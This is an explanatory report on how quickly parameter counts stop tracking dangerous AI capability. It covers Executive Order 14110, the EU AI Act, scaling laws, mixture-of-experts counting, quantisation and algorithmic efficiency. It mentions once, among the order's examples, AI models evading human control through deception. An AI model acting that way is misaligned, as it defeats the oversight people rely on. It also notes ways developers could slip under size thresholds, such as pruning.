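# How quickly parameter counts stop working as a proxy for dangerous capability

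## What parameters are and how laws have used their number

A parameter is a number inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used this count as a rough sign of what a model can do, and one American definition made it a condition for treating a model as dangerous. This had a basis, because for some years larger models were fairly reliably more capable. But small models have improved fast, and a rule based on size stops being useful once a small model can do what only a large one could do before.

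### Parameters, training compute and dangerous capability

A language model turns a passage of text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds these with its own stored numbers (the parameters) through many layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. The training program compares each prediction with the token that really came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of such comparisons, the parameters store the model's knowledge and abilities. Many people call parameters "weights", and the two words mean nearly the same thing in law. *Executive Order 14110*, the order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the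 model's outputs".

Developers often put the parameter count in a model's name, so "8B" means about eight billion. At two bytes each, eight billion parameters fill 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. Four hundred billion fill 800 gigabytes and need a server.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one sum or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb for a simple model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, is

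training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of text, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out the adjustments. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, as does a model with 100 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens. Larger models usually take more compute to train, but parameter count alone doesn't determine how much.

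Neither figure measures ability directly. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks or questions. Most benchmarks cover harmless subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm. The main examples are carrying out cyberattacks, helping someone make a biological weapon, and doing AI research without human direction, which could make AI development too fast for anyone to control.

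### Triggers and their two errors

Testing every model for every danger is expensive, so regulators look for something easier to measure. A trigger is a measured quantity that brings a model under extra duties, such as reporting, outside testing or tighter security, once it passes a set value called the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, gives the example of American banks, which come under closer Federal Reserve scrutiny at $250 billion in assets. The report notes that most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line, so any threshold will misplace some cases.

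A trigger based on size can miss a small model that is dangerous or catch a large one that is harmless. Lawyers call these errors underinclusion and overinclusion. Catching a harmless model takes some of its developer's money and time. Missing a dangerous one means that nobody has to test it before release, and no authority can recall its parameters if the developer publishes them. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite.

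Like training compute, parameter counts are a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that definitions with several layers of proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose. One cause is technical progress. Another is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. For example, a developer who wants to avoid a threshold of ten billion parameters can train a model with 9.9 billion.

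The same paper describes a precedent from the 1990s, when American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting the American computer industry. Eventually the metric became useless, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. That threshold came to cover ordinary computers, whereas a parameter threshold comes to miss the models it should cover, because they get smaller.

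### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order included a parameter count in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the class of model it treated as a security concern. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally learn by self-supervision (from raw data, without human labels), and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". It also had to be useful across many contexts and perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

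The definition joined its conditions with "and", so the size clause could only exclude models that met every other condition. A model of nine billion parameters that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would have had the dangerous performance but fallen outside the definition, because nine billion is not tens of billions. A harmless model of 400 billion parameters would also have fallen outside, because it lacked the dangerous performance. The size clause could therefore make the definition miss dangerous models, but it could not make the definition cover harmless ones.

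In October 2023 this probably seemed harmless, since no nine-billion-parameter language model came near the performance that the definition described. The drafters did guard against other kinds of evasion by including models whose developers had added safeguards against misuse and models that needed only easy modification to become dangerous. They made no similar provision for size. They also did not set an exact number or specify whether to count every parameter a model stores or only those it uses at one time. The difference matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts to process each token.

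The definition mattered less in practice than its wording suggests, because no company had to report to the government based on parameter count alone. The order told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for who had to report, and until it did, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition did shape the government's thinking about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, took up the question of how to treat them.

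NTIA's *Recommendations* on open-weight models illustrate the problem with two Meta models. Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet the definition, beat Llama 2 70B, which was large enough, on a number of benchmarks. Meta released the larger model in July 2023 and the smaller one in April 2024, less than six months after Biden signed the order. The size threshold had stopped separating stronger models from weaker ones within a year, though these were general benchmarks and don't show that a dangerous model had fallen outside the definition. NTIA expected any numerical metric to become outdated as algorithms, model designs and processors improve.

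It also noted a gap that progress had not caused. Some AI tools for biological design have only hundreds of millions of parameters, and many image and video models have no more than ten billion. A parameter threshold set for chatbots does not suit these models, although the biological tools handle the kind of material that worries governments most.

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump's own order on the security of advanced models, signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to determine which models it covers using a classified benchmark of the models' ability in cyber operations, without considering parameter counts.

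### The EU AI Act and a billion parameters

European lawmakers used the number more cautiously. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, mentions a figure once, in one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. Under Recital 98 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as showing "significant generality", meaning competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. Generality is a reason to class a model as general-purpose, which brings documentation duties, but it does not imply that the model is dangerous.

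In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission replaced parameter count as its sign of generality with more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute together with the ability to generate language, images or video. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says this is roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. By the rule of thumb above, that dataset would contain about 17 trillion tokens. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission treats compute as a combined measure of model size and dataset size, so parameter count now counts toward the test only as one factor in compute.

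The Act addresses danger through a separate category, the general-purpose model "with systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs there if technical evaluation shows "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision, considering the criteria in Annex XIII.

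That list still includes parameters after the EU amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, lists "the number of parameters of the model" as the first of seven criteria. The others are the dataset, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark and evaluation results, reach in the European market, and the number of registered users. Annexes XI and XII also require providers of general-purpose models to state the parameter count in their technical documentation.

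Unlike the American rule, Annex XIII sets no threshold for parameter count, so a small model cannot avoid designation by falling below one. A nine-billion-parameter model with alarming evaluation results could still be designated because of those results. The milder risk is that officials take a low count as reassurance. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the Act's thresholds "should be strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Parameter count has no threshold, but that standard is still a fair test of whether the criterion deserves any weight.

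American legislators also still use parameter counts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced on March 26, 2026, would require developers to publish information about their models. The law firm Alston & Bird lists "at least one billion parameters" among the bill's conditions for a foundation model. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* summary, a model must also meet one of four other conditions: performance that could pose serious risks, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or more than 10²⁶ training operations. As in Biden's order, the parameter minimum can only exclude models, but this one is at least ten times lower. LegiScan's page on the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce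 on the day it was introduced.

### Why drafters liked the number

Biden's order does not explain the figure in its definition, so the reasons have to come from people who study such rules. Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Parameter counts do very well on all three.

A developer chooses a model's size before training starts, and so knows in advance which side of a legal threshold the model will fall on. Evaluation results arrive only after training, too late to trigger any duty about how the training is done. Parameters are also easy to count, since the total takes only addition, although mixture-of-experts models complicate this. Two laboratories are therefore unlikely to disagree about a model's parameter count, though they can disagree for months about whether it gives meaningful help with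 a bioweapon.

The main advantage of using parameter counts in law is probably that outsiders can check them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters in a few seconds. The file does not show how much compute went into training, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that checking this may require monitoring the developer's computers, while outsiders may be unable to observe the size of the training data at all. As a warning, they cite an earlier AI rule in New York, where companies judged for themselves whether the rule applied to them and noncompliance was widespread. The advantage is smaller for models that run only on their developer's servers, because outsiders cannot open the file and a regulator must rely on the company's word or on powers of inspection.

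Most specialists nevertheless preferred training compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes it as hard to manipulate and as the input most closely correlated with performance, but notes that a partly redundant backup measure can be useful. This is a reasonable argument for recording parameter counts, but not for requiring a minimum count before oversight applies, because a backup helps only if it can catch models that the main measure misses.

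### When a threshold lapses

These advantages make the number easy to use, but whether it still tracks danger is a separate question, and the answer changes over time. Let N be a fixed parameter threshold, and consider a capability such as finding and exploiting a certain class of software flaw without help. Let n(t) be the parameter count of the smallest model that has this capability at date t. This count can fall as developers learn to do more with fewer parameters, but it cannot rise, because a small model keeps the capability when larger ones appear.

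The threshold lapses for that capability on the first date when n(t) is less than N. From then on, a model below the threshold can have the capability the rule is meant to catch. If the capability had been matching Llama 2 70B's results on the benchmarks NTIA had in mind, a threshold of ten billion parameters would have lapsed by April 2024.

NTIA proposed that the government track a related interval, the "policymaking runway", which is the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. For a parameter threshold N, the interval runs from the first model of any size with the capability to the first one below N. Its length depends on how far above N the first capable model is and how fast n(t) falls. Both can differ between capabilities, so the same threshold can stop working for cyberattack while it still works for biological weapons.

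## Why larger models were more capable, and how parameters are counted now

A parameter threshold rests on the assumption that larger models can do more. Between 2020 and early 2022, developers had good experimental evidence for this from equations that predicted a model's performance from its size. Those equations held only under certain conditions, and developers have since found it worthwhile to depart from those conditions. They have also changed how models use their parameters, so two reasonable counts of the same model's parameters can now differ by a factor of twenty or more.

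### The scaling laws

The equations predict loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these values over many tokens, and lower is better. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the right token.

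Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power of each of three quantities:

- loss ∝ (parameters)^−0.076
- loss ∝ (training tokens)^−0.095
- loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.050

These exponents are small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Multiplying them by a hundred would reduce a loss of 2.5 to about 1.76, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 8% to 17%. That improvement is modest for such a large increase in size, but it was dependable, and the trends held over more than six orders of magnitude.

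Other results in the same paper made the parameter count look like a good summary of a model. The model's shape hardly mattered. For example, a wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrow one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. Gains on the training text also carried over to other kinds of text.

Each law applies only while no other factor limits the model. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes capacity-limited models, which have too few parameters for their data, from data-limited models, which have more parameters than their data can train. Giving a capacity-limited model more text mostly repeats patterns that it can't fully represent. To keep improving their models, developers had to increase parameters and data together, which also increased compute, since compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

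Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make models larger. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers went further and hardly increased the text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), AI21's Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) each trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG trained on 270 billion.

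If every model trains on 300 billion tokens, the formula reduces to compute ≈ 1.8 × 10¹² × parameters, so either number can be calculated from the other. In 2021, a law based on parameter counts would have worked about as well as one based on training compute, and it would have been easier to enforce.

### The Chinchilla result

That advice turned out to be wrong about data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split between size and text for a given amount of compute. They fitted the final loss with a formula:

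loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The middle term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the extra loss from having too little data. Compute is 6ND, so when it is fixed, raising N means lowering D. Loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the best N grows as compute to the power β/(α+β). If α and β were equal, that power would be one half, and N and D would grow at the same rate. The formula gave a power of 0.46, and two other methods gave 0.49 and 0.50. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73.

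Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is and normally falls toward the end of training. The earlier team had used one learning-rate schedule for every model and taken the results for short runs from the middle of long ones, where the loss was still too high. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the two teams also counted parameters differently. The 2020 figures left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, while the 2022 figures included them. Leaving them out barely changes the count for a large model but greatly reduces it for a small one. In one of the smallest models of 2020, with two layers, the embeddings held about 6.4 million parameters and everything else about 0.4 million.

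Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training a model a quarter of Gopher's size with the same compute budget. The model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 academic subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and GPT-3's 43.9%. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On 62 varied BIG-bench tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%.

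This comparison covers only two large training runs, and Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought leakage was less of a concern. The scaling result has held up. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a later reproduction and a study that found the result robust to sizable perturbations.

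In the spring of 2022, a regulatory threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, but not Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and beat them on nearly every test.

### Why compute grows with the square of size

Chinchilla did not break the link between size and compute, but it changed its form. Its ratio was 1.4 trillion tokens to 70 billion parameters, or 20 tokens per parameter, and the best ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues projected stays close to 20 all the way from one billion parameters to ten trillion. If a developer keeps to that ratio, D = 20N, and so

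training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

Doubling a model's size therefore takes four times the compute. The rule gives 1.2 × 10²² FLOP for ten billion parameters and 1.2 × 10²⁶ for a trillion, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' projections of 1.23 × 10²² and 1.27 × 10²⁶.

The rule can also convert compute thresholds into model sizes, and this report later uses it to forecast how long a parameter threshold lasts. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to a model of about 290 billion parameters, and the 10²⁶ FLOP in Biden's order to about 910 billion. A model of 30 billion parameters meets the order's size clause but needs only about 10²³ FLOP to train, a thousandth of the order's reporting threshold.

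If a developer follows the rule, a regulator who knows the training compute learns nothing more from the parameter count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes this argument, and its preliminary ranking of possible triggers rates the correlation with risk as "low to medium" for parameter count and "medium" for training compute. Most developers no longer follow the rule, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

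### More data for every parameter

The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. It doesn't include the cost of using the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters that each token passes through. A company with many users saves money by choosing a smaller model than the ratio would give and training it for longer.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured this shift in August 2025. Its *Open-weight models* page reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight language models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Active parameters are the ones a model uses on a given token, which in models like Chinchilla means all of them. Recent models had roughly 400 tokens of training data per active parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

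A parameter threshold can't distinguish between models of the same size, even if one took far more compute to train. According to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* dataset, Meta's Llama 2 70B took 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, while Llama 3 70B, released nine months later, took 7.9 × 10²⁴, almost ten times as much.

The same figures help explain why Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B on some benchmarks, the case NTIA used to argue against parameter thresholds. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. By the rule of thumb, that took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as Llama 2 70B and more than Chinchilla. A compute threshold would therefore have treated the two Llama models as similar.

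Training a model with N active parameters on r tokens per parameter takes 6 × r × N² FLOP. At 400 tokens per parameter, the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold corresponds to about 65 billion active parameters, compared with 290 billion at 20 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, this 20-fold increase in r makes the model about 4.5 times smaller (the square root of 20).

Not every developer has moved this far. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B on 26. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, more data shrinks the data penalty but not the penalty for having few parameters. Training a small model on more and more text brings steadily smaller gains, so extra text alone can't explain why small models keep improving year after year.

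### Mixture-of-experts models

Most large open-weight models now have two parameter counts instead of one, because they use a mixture-of-experts design. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) describes an early and popular example, Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023.

An ordinary language model passes every token through all of its layers, and each layer contains a large block of parameters, the feed-forward block, that processes the token's list of numbers. Mixtral has eight such blocks in each layer, which the designers call experts. When a token reaches a layer:

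1. A small component, the router, multiplies the token's numbers by its own parameters and produces a score for each expert.
2. The router keeps the two highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to one.
3. Those two experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together in proportion to the weights.
4. The other six experts do nothing, so they cost no computation.

Each of the 32 layers makes its own choice of experts. Jiang and colleagues found little specialisation among the experts, despite the name. The router spread papers on biology, philosophy and physics over them in much the same way.

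The model's total and active parameter counts follow from its published dimensions. Each expert has three tables of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or about 176 million parameters. Eight experts in each of 32 layers make about 45 billion, and the parts that every token uses add about 1.6 billion, for a total of 47 billion. Each token uses only two experts per layer, so the active count is 13 billion. Reading the name "8x7B" as eight separate models of 7 billion parameters gives 56 billion, which is wrong because the eight experts share the rest of the model.

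In a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, because any expert may be needed for the next token. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes, and therefore the training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, its training compute comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10²⁴. Using the total count instead would give 6 × 10²⁵, about eighteen times too high. The model was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, which is close to Chinchilla's ratio, or 400 per active parameter.

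The gap between total and active parameter counts has widened a great deal. Mixtral's total was under four times its active count. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, a ratio of about 27. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that each token effectively uses 16 of 896 experts.

Neither the total nor the active parameter count ranks models reliably by capability. Mixtral scored 70.6% on MMLU, far above the 55.6% of Llama 2 13B, which has the same active count, and about the same as the 69.9% of Llama 2 70B. Some of the gap between Mixtral and Llama 2 13B comes from better training, since Mistral's ordinary seven-billion-parameter model also beat Llama 2 13B, with 62.5%. Mixtral's inactive experts probably account for much of the rest. But a model with a larger total is not always more capable.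 *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, with 196 billion total parameters, came out slightly ahead of DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion. It also describes Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, three billion of them active, and beat several much larger models on coding tasks.

### A 30-billion threshold under both counts

Suppose a law covers models with at least 30 billion parameters and, like Biden's order, doesn't specify which parameters to count. K2-Horizon, an open-source family from November 2026, includes a model with 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. Its total is more than twelve times the threshold, but the model would be exempt if only active parameters counted.

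It was also the best or second-best open-weight model on most benchmarks of coding and agentic work (tasks done over many steps with software tools), according to its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). It beat one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one agentic benchmark and both versions tested on another, though it trailed on expert-level science. A regulator using active parameters would let through a model that competes with closed ones on the kind of work that matters for cyberattacks.

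| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Over 30 billion by total | Over 30 billion by active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | February 2026 | 80 billion | 3 billion | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Yes | Yes |
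| K2-Horizon (largest model described above) | November 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | Yes | No |

The total is the safer choice for a rule of this kind, partly because a developer can enlarge a model without changing its active count. The Korean model A.X K2 has 256 experts per layer where its predecessor had 192, but *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters for both, so a threshold on active parameters would miss the change. However, the total overstates how much computation went into the model, so a rule based on it also catches some models that took fairly little.

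The total is also easier to establish than the active count. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's technical report, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated its active count at 50 billion, less than half the true figure. Fifty billion is exactly 16/896 of 2.8 trillion, so the estimate probably treated every parameter as part of an expert and left out the parts of the model that run on every token.

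### Fewer bits per parameter

A parameter count also used to indicate what hardware a model needed, but quantisation has changed that. Quantisation rounds the parameters so that each takes fewer than the usual 16 bits (two bytes), often eight or four. This shrinks the file without changing the number of parameters, usually with some loss of accuracy. A 16-gigabyte file holds eight billion parameters at 16 bits and 32 billion at four bits, so a model well above a ten-billion-parameter threshold can fit on a good laptop.

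Raschka found that a version of Qwen3-Coder-Next packaged for personal computers took up 48 gigabytes. That is a little under five bits for each of its 80 billion parameters, compared with 160 gigabytes at 16 bits. An inspector who assumed two bytes per parameter would infer from the file size that the model had 24 billion parameters and wrongly clear it under a 30-billion threshold. Larger models can also be stored with fewer bits per parameter. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* page lists a four-bit format, MXFP4, among the features of Kimi K3. At four bits, its 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 at 16 bits.

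Developers can also lower a model's parameter count after training by pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites pruning as a way to do this without necessarily lowering the model's capability or risk. A developer whose model is just above a parameter threshold could prune it to get below.

### Sizes that nobody publishes

All of these problems concern models whose files anyone can open. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the total or active parameter counts of their leading closed models. Outsiders can try to estimate a model's size from how many obscure facts it recalls, but they can't count its parameters. Epoch AI bases some entries in its database on benchmark scores, leaks or partial information about hardware, and marks them as speculative, according to its *Data on AI Models* documentation.

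A regulator with legal powers can demand a model's parameter count, and the EU's documentation rules already require it. Because researchers can't demand it, nearly all the public evidence on how size relates to capability comes from open-weight models, which have usually trailed the best closed ones by some months.

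## Better algorithms and better data

Training a small model on more text brings diminishing returns, so developers also try to get more out of the same text and compute. They change the model's design, the training algorithm, and the choice of text. Researchers usually express the resulting improvement as a reduction in training compute. A developer can use the saved compute to train further and get a better model of the same size.

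### What a model of fixed size can gain

The clearest test with model size held fixed is a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 processors to train a language model with about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The fastest run to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text wins. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold speedup. Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, estimated in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations rather than running the same operations faster.

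A 31-fold gain in 22 months overstates the pace of discovery, because the contest began with a design close to GPT-2's. METR found that the first 20 records mostly applied or adapted published techniques. Gundlach spreads the whole gain over the years since 2019, which gives about 1.6-fold a year with model size and training text fixed. The rate may be lower for larger models, since some of the techniques probably work only on models this small.

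Muon, an optimiser that came out of the contest, has spread to large models. An optimiser is the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters. The usual one, AdamW, sets a separate step size for each parameter. Muon adjusts a whole table of parameters at once, reshaping the proposed change so that it has roughly equal strength in every direction. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimiser reached any given loss with 48% to 52% of the FLOP that AdamW needed. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek used Muon to pretrain GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

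The saving in training time can be smaller than the saving in data. In the experiments in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW whenever both had the same amount of data, but AdamW did better on language models when both had the same training time. Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its training time.

Changes to a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, have mostly saved less compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) varied the components of a small model one at a time and measured the compute it needed to reach the same loss. Better normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing between layers in a steady range, gave one of the larger gains but saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the designs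 developers used before 2017, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate, based on other researchers' results, that mixture-of-experts designs give about a twofold saving. This saving doesn't help a developer stay under a threshold on total parameters, because inactive experts count toward the total. The Chinchilla correction to the training recipe does help, since it uses compute to train on more text with fewer parameters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it gave a 3.7-fold saving at 2023 compute levels.

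### Measuring efficiency across the field

Researchers measure progress beyond small experiments by comparing released models. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is f.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and other researchers, estimated the gain from better algorithms using hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year and a 22,000-fold reduction over the period. The estimate wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for biases in the data could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

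That work measured pretraining only, and individual benchmarks are a poor basis for a longer record. Within a year or two, the best models score close to 100% and the benchmark stops telling them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting many benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

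score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%, and one three units more capable 95%. The construction then goes as follows:

1. Collect the scores that models have achieved. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three scores or fewer.
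2. Search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Models that took both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two.
3. Fix the scale, because the formula depends only on differences. The paper gave WinoGrande, an older test of what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The public index uses a rescaled version. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian statistical model, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of each unknown quantity.

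The ECI reduces ability to one number, which hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on a benchmark using images, than their overall capability predicted. A small model that is unusually good at cyberattack could likewise have a modest ECI score.

To separate compute from software, meaning algorithms and data together, Ho and colleagues assumed that

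C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. Models in a family that share one recipe have the same b, so comparing the large and small ones gives k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, Ho and colleagues calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among leading ones. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

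Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The Llama 2 family gave a fourfold saving a year and the Llama 3.1 family gave a 20-fold saving, while the full range ran from no saving to 50-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess was about tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

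### Why catching up is faster than leading

Those figures describe the leading models. In December 2025, Aaron Scher measured how quickly other models catch up with them in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

Scher took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each level of the index, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. Among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year across the levels and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. His overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

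The lines are based on few models, and their slopes vary widely. One capability level implied a saving of 30,000-fold a year and another only about twofold. A commenter on LessWrong attributed this to Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used so much compute that almost any later model would look efficient. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. The commenter withdrew that explanation but still thought the method unreliable. He also pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and that recent models use more computation on each answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Even so, their forecasts of the saving for one capability level over the following year were fairly close, at 20-fold for Scher and about 13-fold for the commenter.

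Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, has 30 billion, three billion of them active, and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. Better pretraining let the smaller base model perform about as well as the larger one with less than half the total parameters. After further training, the smaller model beat the larger one when it reasoned at length before answering.

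Followers have an advantage over leaders because they know the capability is achievable, can often read how someone else achieved it, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on such outputs from their sixfold estimate, whereas Scher included them. The two methods also choose different models. Scher's lines follow the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, while a leader uses as much compute as it needs to be first.

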